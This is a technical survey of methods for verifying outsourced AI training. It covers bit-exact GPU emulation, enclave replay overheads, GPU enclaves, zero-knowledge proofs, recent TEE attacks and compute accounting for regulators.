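NVIDIA doesn't publish these details, so researchers find them by running chosen inputs through the chip. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) had the tensor core add 1, −1 and a tiny number. The ones cancel, so the exact answer is the tiny number. The A100 generation returned $2^{-24}$ correctly but returned 0 for $2^{-25}$, which shows how many bits the tensor core keeps while adding. *Hawkeye*'s CPU simulator then matched the GPUs on all 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices.

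Hand-picked inputs can still miss unusual behaviour, so Khattak and Mikaitis also compared their models with the chips on millions of random inputs. They found, for example, that the V100 keeps one more binary place of the other numbers in a sum when 2.25 comes from 1.5 × 1.5 than when it comes from 1 × 2.25. Models without this detail gave wrong results in 15.5% of random 16-bit tests on the A100. A user later found another peculiarity that affects only extremely small numbers. A model without it failed 0.006% of the tests in that range, but one wrong bit is enough for an honest provider to be rejected.

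### How the software divides the work

A perfect model of the tensor core isn't enough, because software decides which products go into which group. Badash and colleagues illustrate hardware differences with the sum

$$65504\times1 + 1\times0.001 - 65504\times1 + 1\times0.001,$$

which gives 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Yet both they and Khattak and Mikaitis found that the tensor cores of these two chips add in the same way. The largest product is just below $2^{16}$, so the core should keep binary places only down to $2^{-9}$, or about 0.00195. It should cut off both small terms and return 0 on either chip. The A100's software presumably divided the sum so that the large numbers cancelled separately. This could also explain why the A40 and the A100 disagreed in Cankaya's tests, since Khattak and Mikaitis group their tensor cores together.

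For most matrix products, how the sum is divided into parts depends on cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library. Yang and colleagues worked out the division by placing 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny number in a row of zeros. If all three are in the same part and the tiny number comes first, it is lost to rounding when 1,024 is added, before the large numbers cancel. If the large numbers are both in a later part, they cancel there and the tiny number remains in the total. Moving the large pair along the row therefore shows where each part ends. In one case on the GB300, cuBLAS divided a sum of 576 products into three parts of 192.

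They then wrote their own kernels with the same divisions and tested them on 110,813 random matrix shapes on the GB300. The results matched cuBLAS in all but 60 cases, all caused by a bug in cuBLAS. In a sum of 8,648 products, for example, cuBLAS left out the last eight. An enclave that added all 8,648 would reject an honest provider, so an emulator has to reproduce the bug.

These kernels run on GPU tensor cores, but Cankaya combined a tensor-core model and a catalogue of cuBLAS kernels in an emulator that runs entirely on a CPU. It reproduced an A100's forward pass through all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B bit for bit. Parts of the model also matched on the L40S and H100. The emulator must also reproduce exponentials, which GPUs approximate with built-in tables, so Cankaya recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB file. The remaining failure was on the H100 with a 100-token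 input, where cuBLAS used a kernel the emulator didn't cover and 37.9% of the entries in one matrix product differed.

### How slow the simulation is

Badash and colleagues measured their simulator on an Apple M4 Pro, a laptop and desktop processor. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in bfloat16 took 48 seconds when simulating the H100's arithmetic and 53 seconds when simulating the A100's. The H100 simulation therefore ran at about 1.4 billion multiplications per second.

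A block of four Llama-3.1-8B layers has about 870 million weights. The forward and backward passes together require roughly three multiplications per weight for each token, so one token would take about 1.8 seconds. Replaying the block for eight steps, with 16 samples per batch and 100 tokens per sample, would take about six and a half hours, compared with about 48 seconds per block for ordinary replay in the AFTUNE enclave. Badash and colleagues call their speeds a baseline and haven't yet optimised the simulator.

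Cankaya is much more optimistic, estimating that about three large server processors could recompute 3,200 sequences a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Emulation would require at least ten times as many processors. Even then, each processor would have to emulate more than 500 times as fast as the one Badash and colleagues measured. A 192-core server chip would explain part of that difference, but Cankaya gives no measured emulation time.

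### What training adds

The published emulators cover matrix products or inference. Much of the work carries over to the backward pass, because working backward through a weight matrix takes two more matrix products. If a layer computes $Y=XW$, with one row per token, then

$$\nabla X=\nabla Y\,W^{\top},\qquad \nabla W=X^{\top}\nabla Y.$$

The tensor cores add in the same way as before, but the matrices have different shapes. Building an emulator therefore also requires knowing which kernels cuBLAS uses for those shapes.

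Atomic additions are a harder obstacle. Their order depends on which threads finish first, so an emulator can't reproduce it unless the GPU recorded it. Besides attention kernels, some kernels for the backward pass of normalisation layers use them. A provider that wants bit-exact checks must therefore switch to deterministic kernels, whatever hardware the client uses.

The optimizer updates each weight separately, so the order of addition is less of a concern. But AdamW's update includes a square root and a division, and the enclave would have to match the GPU's precision and approximations for both. It would also have to fuse multiplications with additions wherever the GPU does. None of the tensor-core emulators includes an optimizer.

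Large runs also split each batch across many GPUs and add up the gradients that each GPU computes. The rounding depends on the order of addition, so the enclave would have to recompute every GPU's gradients and add them in the same order. Neither RepOps nor the rounding logs cover this case.

Providers can solve much of this themselves. Yang and colleagues describe the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. Its developers replaced cuBLAS with their own matrix library, and replaced atomic additions with separate buffers that are summed in a fixed order. This makes the run repeatable on the same hardware, but a CPU enclave would still need an emulator for all of the software's kernels. None of the works described here reproduces a complete tensor-core training step on a CPU.

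A CPU enclave could still emulate the forward pass exactly and use a tolerance only for gradients and weights. This would protect the bfloat16 activations, where a tolerance is weakest, because a provider that slightly shifted the output of layer 4 would fail the hash comparison. The forward pass is about a third of the work, so emulating it at the speed Badash and colleagues measured would take a little over two hours per block.

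## What recording and checking cost

Simulating a GPU bit for bit would take an enclave hours per block, so practical systems replay blocks and accept small numerical differences. In AFTUNE, this approach has four overheads: recording slows training, the record takes up disk space, the provider has to rebuild the starting weights of some blocks, and the enclave has to replay the blocks. The provider bears the first two on every job, even if the client never checks anything. The other two grow with the number of blocks the client chooses to check.

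### Slower training and storage

Jin and colleagues trained on NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs with 96 GB of memory and ran the checks in a 16 GB enclave on Intel Xeon Gold 5520+ processors. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on mental-health conversations, and two image models on photographs from ImageNet. Each run used 2,048 samples, batches of 16, plain gradient descent and every eighth checkpoint.

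| Model | Layers × steps per block | Training without recording (s) | Training with recording (s) | Slowdown | Storage (GB) | Enclave time per block (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 × 4 | 114.1 | 150.1 | 32% | 314.9 | 25.1 |
| | 4 × 8 | 114.1 | 135.6 | 19% | 213.5 | 58.0 |
| | 4 × 16 | 114.1 | 129.8 | 14% | 164.6 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 62.8 | 85.7 | 36% | 201.0 | 21.0 |
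| | 4 × 8 | 62.8 | 76.1 | 21% | 146.2 | 48.2 |
| | 4 × 16 | 62.8 | 74.0 | 18% | 131.3 | 76.2 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 4 × 4 | 24.1 | 44.1 | 83% | 35.2 | 9.4 |
| | 8 × 8 | 24.1 | 34.8 | 44% | 19.1 | 25.6 |
| | 16 × 16 | 24.1 | 30.1 | 25% | 9.8 | 74.1 |
| ViT-Large | 8 × 4 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 71% | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| | 16 × 8 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 31% | 2.9 | 15.3 |
| | 16 × 16 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 26% | 2.3 | 21.7 |

Larger blocks leave fewer edges to hash and save, so they slow training less. The slowdown is also smaller for the language models, because hashing takes a smaller share of their training time.

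The main results are for plain gradient descent, and many customers could expect a larger slowdown. With AdamW, the provider also has to hash and save an optimizer state twice the size of the weights. The slowdown rose from 21% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 44% to 81% for DINOv2-Giant and from 31% to 66% for ViT-Large. Qwen2.5-14B didn't fit in the GPU's memory with AdamW.

LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, reduced the slowdown to 16% for Llama-3.1-8B and 14% for Qwen2.5-14B. Recording added 7.4 seconds to the Llama run, compared with 13.3 without LoRA. The percentage slowdown fell less sharply because LoRA also makes the training itself faster.

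Jin and colleagues also tried recording the run so that an enclave could check one complete training step at a time. This slowed the training of Llama-3.1-8B by 83% and took 333 GB, but the model was still too large for the enclave to check.

All these runs were short. In the Llama run with four layers and eight steps per block, the provider saved 146 GB in 76 seconds, or nearly 2 GB per second. In a longer job, the disks would have to keep up that rate for hours, and the experiments don't show whether they could. The provider can delete the record when the client has finished checking, so the cost of storage depends largely on how long the client wants to be able to audit again.

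### What a full check would take

Jin and colleagues report the enclave time for one block but not for a whole run. With four layers and eight steps per block, the Llama run has 128 blocks, and replaying them all takes

$$128 \times 48.2\ \text{s} \approx 6{,}170\ \text{s},$$

or about 1 hour and 43 minutes. This is 98 times as long as the 62.8 seconds of GPU training. A 1% sample therefore takes one enclave about as long as the training itself.

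The calculation assumes that every block takes as long as the measured one and that a single enclave does all the work. The ratio is almost the same for Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers and therefore 192 blocks. Re-executing them all would take 98 times as long as training the model.

The ratio depends on the block size. For Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layers × steps per block | Blocks in the run | Enclave time for all blocks | Multiple of GPU training time | Enclave time for 44 blocks |
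|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 512 | 3.0 hours | 171 | 15 minutes |
| 4 × 8 | 128 | 1.7 hours | 98 | 35 minutes |
| 4 × 16 | 64 | 1.4 hours | 78 | 56 minutes |

A full check takes less time with larger blocks because each block adds a fixed overhead. Checking an eight-step block takes 48.2 seconds, and a sixteen-step block takes 28 seconds more, or 3.5 seconds per added step. At that rate, the eight steps account for 28 of the 48.2 seconds. The enclave probably spends the other 20 on work it does once per block, such as loading and hashing the weights.

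By contrast, smaller blocks reduce the work for a client that samples, because the number of checks it needs doesn't depend on block size. In a long run, about 44 random checks give a 99% chance of catching a provider that corrupted a tenth of the blocks. But smaller blocks also slow the training more, so a provider that has to pay for recording on every job will prefer larger blocks than a client that pays for the enclave.

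Because of the fixed overhead, replaying everything can take longer than training in the enclave from the start. ViT-Large has 24 layers, so with up to 16 layers and 16 steps per block it has 16 blocks. Replaying them all would take the enclave roughly 350 seconds, while training the model entirely in the enclave took 211 seconds. A client that wants every step checked, and whose model fits in the enclave, would do better to train it there and skip the recording.

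Enclaves can work on different blocks at the same time, so 98 of them could check the whole Llama run in about the time it took to train. Working in parallel doesn't reduce the total cost, however. If, for illustration, an enclave server cost a tenth as much per hour as the GPU, a full check would cost about ten times as much as the training. Checking a 1% sample would add about a tenth to the cost of training.

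Sampling takes less time relative to training as jobs get longer, because the number of checks needed to catch a given share of bad blocks hardly grows. For three epochs over 100,000 samples, the same setup would need about 2.6 hours of GPU training, and recording would add 32 minutes. A full check would take one enclave about ten and a half days, whereas 44 checks would still take 35 minutes. This makes sampling practical against a provider that skips work, but the number of checks needed to catch a single edited block grows with the length of the job.

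### Preparing the blocks

When the provider stores only every eighth checkpoint, rebuilding a block's starting weights for Llama-3.1-8B takes up to 15.1 seconds, compared with about 27 seconds for ordinary training over the same 56 steps. Rebuilding takes less time, probably because the provider can use the recorded activations and gradients to rebuild only the block's four layers.

Jin and colleagues point out that checking leaves the accelerators free for other work, but this applies only to the replay in the enclave. The preparation runs on the provider's GPUs and would take up to 11 minutes for 44 blocks, which is modest compared with 2.6 hours of training. With AdamW, the worst-case preparation time for one block rises to 22.4 seconds, and the enclave time rises from 48.2 to 83.0 seconds.

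If the client wants most of the blocks, repeating the training once and saving the starting weights along the way takes less computation than preparing the blocks one by one. Keeping every checkpoint avoids both but makes the record larger.

### Checking during training

Ge and colleagues' method does not require storing a large record or preparing blocks, because the enclave holds the current weights. They paired one RTX PRO 6000 with an enclave that had 64 virtual processors and measured one epoch of training on each task. They trained GPT-2 to turn structured data into sentences (WebNLG and E2E), and RoBERTa to judge whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

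| Model and task | GPU alone (s) | Slowdown when checking 10% of steps | Slowdown when checking 15% | Training wholly in the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, WebNLG | 109 | 5.6% | 11.8% | 9.2 times as long |
| GPT-2 Small, E2E | 119 | 6.9% | 17.7% | 9.2 times |
| GPT-2 Medium, WebNLG | 278 | 4.6% | 11.7% | 8.3 times |
| GPT-2 Medium, E2E | 302 | 4.4% | 14.2% | 8.4 times |
| RoBERTa Base, QQP | 583 | 14.5% | 24.1% | 8.6 times |
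| RoBERTa Base, MNLI | 632 | 14.9% | 26.3% | 8.0 times |
| RoBERTa Large, QQP | 1,724 | 10.8% | 26.2% | 9.0 times |
| RoBERTa Large, MNLI | 1,873 | 13.5% | 30.2% | 8.5 times |

Ge and colleagues estimated the figures in the last column by timing five steps and multiplying, because a full epoch in the enclave would have taken too long. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, a check takes about 20 times as long as a training step. Checking 2% of the steps slowed training by 13.0%, and checking 5% slowed it by 30.6%.

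The percentages do not include the enclave itself. The provider has to rent or own a machine with 64 virtual processors and 512 GB of memory for the whole run, and keep it busy for much of that time.

When the enclave has spare processors, most of the delay comes from communication. Training RoBERTa Base on QQP took 84 seconds longer with 10% of steps checked, and the GPU spent 47 seconds waiting between sending a gradient and receiving the seed for the noise. The checks ran alongside the training and barely slowed it.

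Checking slows training when new checks arrive faster than the enclave can finish them. One check takes 166 core-seconds for RoBERTa Base, which is 166 seconds of work for one processor core. For RoBERTa Large it takes 3.4 times as much, or about 560 core-seconds. Split across the roughly 62 worker processes that Ge and colleagues used, the RoBERTa Large check would take about nine seconds. A training step of RoBERTa Large on QQP takes about 1.2 seconds. If one step in ten is checked, a new check arrives every twelve seconds and the workers can keep up. If 15% of steps are checked, one arrives every eight seconds, so the queue fills and training has to wait. By this estimate, the workers can check at most about one step in seven or eight without delaying training.

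The measurements fit this estimate. A full queue blocked training for 62 seconds at a rate of 10%, 345 seconds at 15% and 933 seconds at 20%. A larger model reaches the limit at a lower rate, and the provider then has to add processors or accept a slower run. Dividing the enclave's workers equally among four simultaneous checks, instead of using them all for one check at a time, made the whole run 18% longer.

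### Training inside GPU enclaves

A GPU with its own enclave could make recording and replay unnecessary. The provider would run the whole training program inside hardware that the client can attest, so no step would go unchecked and the client wouldn't have to set a tolerance. The overhead comes mostly from encrypting data sent between the chips.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Zhu et al., 2026) found that transfers between CPU and GPU are an important source of delay during inference on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. Training on several GPUs causes much more traffic because the GPUs exchange gradients.

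Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied the common arrangement in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The GPUs then add up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With $n$ GPUs, each exchange takes $2(n-1)$ rounds. Every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives in each round, so it performs $4(n-1)$ cryptographic operations per exchange, or 12 with four GPUs. The language model GPT-2 XL needs 142 exchanges per training step, so each of the four GPUs performs 1,704 operations per step.

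Training on four GPUs took on average 8.7 times as long with enclaves as without them, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. The usual software sends many small packets so that communication can overlap with computation, but this is slow when every packet has to be encrypted. When Lee and colleagues increased the packet size from 44 MB to about 430 MB, the slowdown for GPT-2 XL fell to a factor of 3.0.

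These figures come partly from a simulation. NVIDIA hadn't released the drivers for training on several GPUs in one enclave, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption routines for the GPU. They compared the routines with a real enclave only on a single H100, so the comparison didn't cover encryption between GPUs.

Measurements on the newer Blackwell generation are far better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used one server with eight B200 GPUs, which encrypt the traffic on the NVLink connections between them. They switched the protection on and off on the same machine:

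| Training run on eight B200 GPUs | Without enclave (s) | With enclave (s) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 41 billion weights, bfloat16 | 13.95 | 15.8 | 13% |
| The same model in an 8-bit format | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights | 2.16 | 2.40 | 11% |

The arithmetic ran at the same speed, and the whole slowdown came from encrypted communication. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They measured only speed and did not test whether the enclave is secure.

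For a provider that has such a server, GPU enclaves seem to add less overhead. Running every step in the enclave slows training by 13%, whereas AFTUNE's recording alone slows it by 14% to 36%. The comparison is rough, since the models and machines differ. With GPU enclaves, the client also has to trust the GPU's maker, not just the processor's, and the attested program is a complete training system instead of a small checker.

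The advantage is uncertain for jobs that need more than one server. With the enclave switched on, a GPU can't exchange data directly with the network card, so data sent between GPUs on different servers has to pass through both servers' processors. The encrypted connection between processor and GPU carried about 10 GB per second in the tests, and adding processor threads didn't make it faster. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across servers. A coming standard, TDISP, should let GPUs and network cards join the enclave directly, but it needs hardware and drivers that weren't available for their system.

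A provider with older GPUs could still use a GPU enclave for the checking alone. For a four-layer block of Llama-3.1-8B, the enclave would load at most about 5 GB, which takes half a second at 10 GB per second. The computation would take about another half-second at the original training speed. Even with time added for hashing and disk reads, the check should take a few seconds instead of 48. This rough estimate suggests that AFTUNE's enclave is slow mostly because it runs on a CPU.

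### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted hardware, but so far they have required too much computation to be used for large training runs. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that this is a limitation of existing designs. They expect a working prototype for pretraining frontier models could be ready in about 36 months.

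Existing systems prove each calculation in full and work with whole numbers in a finite field instead of the rounded numbers GPUs use. Peigné and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, the most advanced system for fine-tuning, takes about 250 seconds to prove one LoRA step on a model with 13 billion weights. They also cite an estimate that proving a frontier run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

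Their own design is closer to AFTUNE than to those systems, because it too relies on commitments and random checks:

1. The trainer commits to the model's design, its starting weights and the dataset.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six tensors per layer at every step. Devices on the network cables separately hash the traffic between servers, so that the trainer can't invent a run that never took place.
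3. The auditor picks a step, and the trainer repeats it on its GPUs.
4. A proving program checks a random sample of the results against the commitments and produces a short proof. The sample has 4,605 entries for most of the large matrix products.

If at least 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, this sample misses them with a probability of $10^{-20}$. But it would usually miss a trainer's changes to a handful of entries among millions.

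Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost of proving a training step for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, and assume a training budget of $100 million. Checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the elementary equations that make up a proof, and a complete step needs about $2.6\times10^{13}$. They assume 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion constraints per second, so proving one step would take about seven hours and cost $14,000.

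The auditor limits the cost by proving only a few steps completely. For a run of 100,000 steps, the suggested plan has ten complete proofs and 10,600 smaller ones, most of which cover a single operation. It costs about $326,000, or a third of a percent of the budget. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, which is 14 times the budget. The scheme's feasibility therefore depends on sampling as much as AFTUNE's does. If a trainer cheated in a tenth of all steps, the ten complete proofs would have about a 65% chance of catching it, though the smaller proofs and the network records would raise that chance.

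Training also runs 2% to 10% slower, mostly because it has to be bit-exact. Peigné and colleagues measured the slowdown from bit-exactness on a Llama model with seven billion weights, using eight H100s, and it ranged from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192. Frontier developers often split individual layers across GPUs, which those tests didn't do. The available deterministic methods for combining the results of split layers reduce the bandwidth between GPUs by 64% to 89%, and the custom routine that should avoid this loss doesn't exist yet.

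The remaining figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is the backward pass, since nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model, even one with a million weights, in the GPU's own number format. They write that failing to solve this problem would force them to redesign the protocol. Their paper describes a plausible route to affordable proofs, but a provider can't yet use it to convince a client.

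### Kinds of training without measurements

The experiments with recording and replay in an enclave cover small jobs. AFTUNE's largest model had 14 billion weights, and its runs lasted 128 steps. Ge and colleagues used one GPU and models with at most a few hundred million weights. No experiment has applied the method to the pretraining of a large language model, to thousands of GPUs, to mixture-of-experts models or to reinforcement learning.

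Pretraining would make the record much larger. For Llama-3.1-8B, saving the activations and gradients at eight layer boundaries takes about 130 kilobytes per token, excluding the model's final output. At that rate, the record for a trillion tokens would take up about 130 petabytes. The provider would have to delete most of it during the run, after the client had chosen which blocks to check.

Pretraining also uses much larger batches. The AFTUNE enclave took about 3.5 seconds to replay one step of four layers with 16 samples. With 16,000 samples of the same length, it would take about an hour per step, or about eight hours for a block of eight steps. Splitting the samples across several enclaves and summing their gradients could shorten this, but Jin and colleagues don't test it.

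When training runs on thousands of GPUs, a single GPU that takes longer to hash or save its share of the record makes all the others wait at the next exchange of gradients. The 21% slowdown in these small experiments may therefore underestimate the slowdown on a large cluster. Larger batches would reduce it, though, because the provider would hash the weights less often per sample.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts, which a small router chooses by score. Asad and Grunseid have measured the cost of training such a model in GPU enclaves. Replay adds a difficulty because a rounding difference can make the checking enclave choose a different expert when two have nearly equal scores. An honest provider's result would then differ from the enclave's by far more than ordinary rounding allows. The provider would probably have to record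 the router's choices too, as Peigné and colleagues propose for their proofs.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score for each and trains on them. The client can't hash this training data in advance because the model hasn't written it yet. The enclave would have to check the answers and the scores as well as the training steps. Checking one answer from Llama-3.1-8B took the AFTUNE enclave 6 to 13 seconds, so checking the 1,000 answers that might go into a single training step would take roughly two to three and a half hours. The provider would also have to generate the answers in float32, since the tolerance for bfloat16 answers is too loose to be safe.

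## What a passed check does not prove

If the enclave is sound, a "pass" means that the blocks the client chose follow from their recorded inputs. Since October 2025, researchers have shown several times that someone who controls the machine can steal an enclave's signing keys or forge its attestation. Even with sound hardware, the provider may have left part of the training out of the record, or the agreed data may have been harmful.

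### Attacks on enclaves since 2025

In October 2025, a team including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer. This is a small circuit board inserted between the processor and a memory module to watch or disturb the encrypted traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, the team extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With those keys, they could also run AI programs without any protection and pass them off as running in an NVIDIA GPU enclave.

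*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper board that makes the memory discard some of the processor's writes. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption hides the data but does not show how old it is. On TDX, the team started a virtual machine with their own program, replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program, and obtained a valid attestation report for the false measurement. They could also read the memory of other protected virtual machines, though only in TDX's default mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier interposers for current server memory could only observe memory traffic.

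Two attacks on SEV-SNP that became public in November 2026 need no interposer. *Mior* (2026), from ETH Zurich, interferes with how SEV-SNP starts up. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers read and changed a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the attestation report of a harmless one. *SKYFALL*, from ETH Zurich and Google, only reads data, such as a disk-encryption key.

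| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the memory | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD plan no fix |
| DDRop | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | $159 in parts | The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publication |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS | A plug-in device such as a graphics card | AMD firmware dated 12 August 2026, with an update for server makers planned for December |
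| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | None | AMD microcode dated 12 August 2026, with an update for server makers planned for November |

The hypervisor is the program that manages a server's virtual machines, and the BIOS is the server's start-up software. A dishonest provider with its own servers controls both.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan to fix TEE.fail either. A client can refuse AMD machines that lack the fix for Mior, because the attestation report includes the firmware version, but it can't rule out machines with an interposer this way.

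These discoveries also cast doubt on older results. A client that learned of Mior in November 2026 can't tell whether a check that passed on an AMD machine the previous spring was genuine. An AFTUNE client can repeat the check on a patched machine if the provider still has the record, but a client of Ge and colleagues' system may have only the old certificate.

### Forged passes and leaked weights

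If the enclave's server is in the provider's building, the provider can open the server's case as well as control its software. With a stolen attestation key, the provider doesn't need the enclave. It can sign a report containing the expected code hash and its own public key, accept the client's list of blocks, and answer "pass" to each one without re-executing any of them.

Checking more blocks doesn't help against a fake enclave. Suppose 44 checks in a genuine enclave would catch a cheating provider with 99% probability, but there is a 10% chance that the enclave is fake. The overall chance of detection is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and replaying every block would raise it only to 90%.

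Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who has the key that signs a chip's reports, or can certify such a key, can in principle produce valid reports without the chip. A provider could therefore buy a second server, extract its key and forge reports without touching the server that does the checking. To prevent this, a client can accept reports from only one chip, which the report identifies, and keep the server containing it under seal or guard.

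An attack that only reads memory is less useful against AFTUNE, because the weights and recorded states already belong to the provider, which committed to them before the client chose any blocks. The same attack would do far more damage to an enclave in the training loop. If that enclave derives its coin tosses and noise seeds from a random-number generator whose state is in memory, a provider that reads the state can predict both, which lets it avoid every check and cancel the noise.

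The weights are at risk when someone other than the provider hosts the enclave. Each AFTUNE check loads the weights of one block, and a client hosting the enclave could copy them using an attack that reads its memory. For Llama-3.1-8B with four layers per block, the client could request checks of all eight layer blocks from the last few steps and copy the finished layers during about six minutes of checking.

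The provider and the client would therefore each have reason to object to using the other's building. A guarded site that both can inspect would reduce the risk. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, also recommends enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them.

### Diverted connections and bugs in the checker

A provider may also be able to deceive the client while every chip works as designed, because attestation shows which software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with the encryption used on the web. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying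 messages so that the client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one.

A sensible precaution for replay would be to put the verdict into the signed report. The report's 64-byte field could contain a hash of the verdict, the block's position, the commitments and the client's challenge. A diverted connection might still expose the client's requests, but an attacker would have to forge a report to present a false verdict.

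The checking program can also have bugs. It loads gigabytes of data written by the provider, and a malformed file might exploit a memory error to take control of the program after attestation. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, adds a more privileged component to the enclave that hashes every input in order. The user computes the expected hash and rejects the result if the enclave's hash differs. This increased the training time of a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 by 0.47%.

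*EXIA* works only if the user knows all the inputs, but an AFTUNE client has only hashes of the weights. *EXIA* also wouldn't catch a malformed file that the provider had committed to from the start, because the client would expect that file. A small checker that accepts only number arrays of the expected size would probably be a better defence.

### Gaps and joins in the record

Replay tests only the training that the provider recorded, which may not be all the training it did. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Choi and colleagues (2023), a verifier has to establish that a record is both faithful and unique. A record is faithful if running the declared program produces the claimed results, which replay can test. It is unique if nobody could in practice produce the same record without running that program. To establish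 uniqueness, the verifier needs additional tests that false records would fail.

A provider could falsify a record by joining pieces of different runs. Suppose it trains honestly for the first half of the three-epoch job, trains on secret data without recording it, then records the second half starting from the altered weights. The weights change for no recorded reason at the single join, so only eight of about 18,750 blocks would fail, one for each group of layers. A sample of 44 random checks has about a 2% chance of including one of them.

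Baker and colleagues therefore recommend applying tests that need little computation to every segment rather than relying on a sample. One test, from Choi and colleagues, checks for abrupt jumps in the size of the weight changes. If every eighth checkpoint is saved, the enclave would have to read 293 checkpoints, or about 4.4 TB, and compare each with the next. At 1 GB per second this would take a little over an hour, while a full replay would take ten and a half days.

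A secret run of thousands of steps would probably stand out in this test, but one of a few dozen steps might not, because neighbouring checkpoints are 64 steps apart. The provider could also disguise a large jump by spreading it over 100 step blocks. But then 800 blocks would fail, and 44 random checks would have an 85% chance of finding at least one of them.

Another test relies on memorisation. Models tend to do unusually well on examples they have just trained on. If the model at the end of a segment does not do unusually well on the recorded data, the provider probably trained on something else.

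A record with no splices can still be misleading. If the provider controls the order of the examples, the starting weights or some synthetic data, it may find a combination that produces the weights it wants through correct training steps. Choi and colleagues therefore propose a verifiably random data order and, for models trained from scratch, verifiably random starting weights. The order could be derived from a random number published after the provider has committed to the dataset, so that any attack that needs a particular order would fail.

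A random order doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because its data doesn't exist in advance, and is difficult to combine with a curriculum that goes from easy examples to hard ones. Baker and colleagues add that researchers have done only limited testing of these methods, and that a new kind of attack might evade them.

### Accounting for all the chips

A second training run on the provider's other GPUs may not matter to a customer, who mainly cares about the model it receives, but it may matter a great deal to a regulator. A company could obtain a certificate for a model trained with the promised noise, then train another without noise and offer that one to the public. To catch this, the regulator would have to check which model answers the public's queries. If a rule limits training itself, the regulator also has to find out what all the company's chips were doing.

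Attestation doesn't prove that a server is running only the attested workload. Gloria Z notes that a server running an attested virtual machine can also run a second, unmonitored one, and the isolation between them keeps the first from detecting it.

As Baker and colleagues describe it, Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, requires chips that securely log some values. A replay of the declared training has to reproduce those values, so a hidden run could leave log entries that match no declared run.

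Compute accounting can use simpler measurements. The verifier counts the hours that the chips were running, for example with electricity meters, and estimates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}}.$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it varies from below 1% to around 90% and is the method's weak point.

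Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, which makes 720,000 chip-hours, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. The company declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations. If the regulator assumes a utilisation of 50%, the run accounts for about 556,000 chip-hours. The other 164,000 would be enough for a second run almost a third as large. But if the company achieved only 40%, its declared run took about 694,000 chip-hours, leaving only 26,000 unexplained. The regulator can't tell from these figures whether the company is hiding a run or is inefficient.

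A much smaller gap can matter. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs of the same speed and a limit of 10²⁴ operations. The limit comes from a treaty proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A secret run using 1% of capacity would reach it in about 100 days. In the previous example, the uncertainty about utilisation alone corresponds to 19% of capacity.

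Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping honest companies reach it. The verifier can also compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared program.

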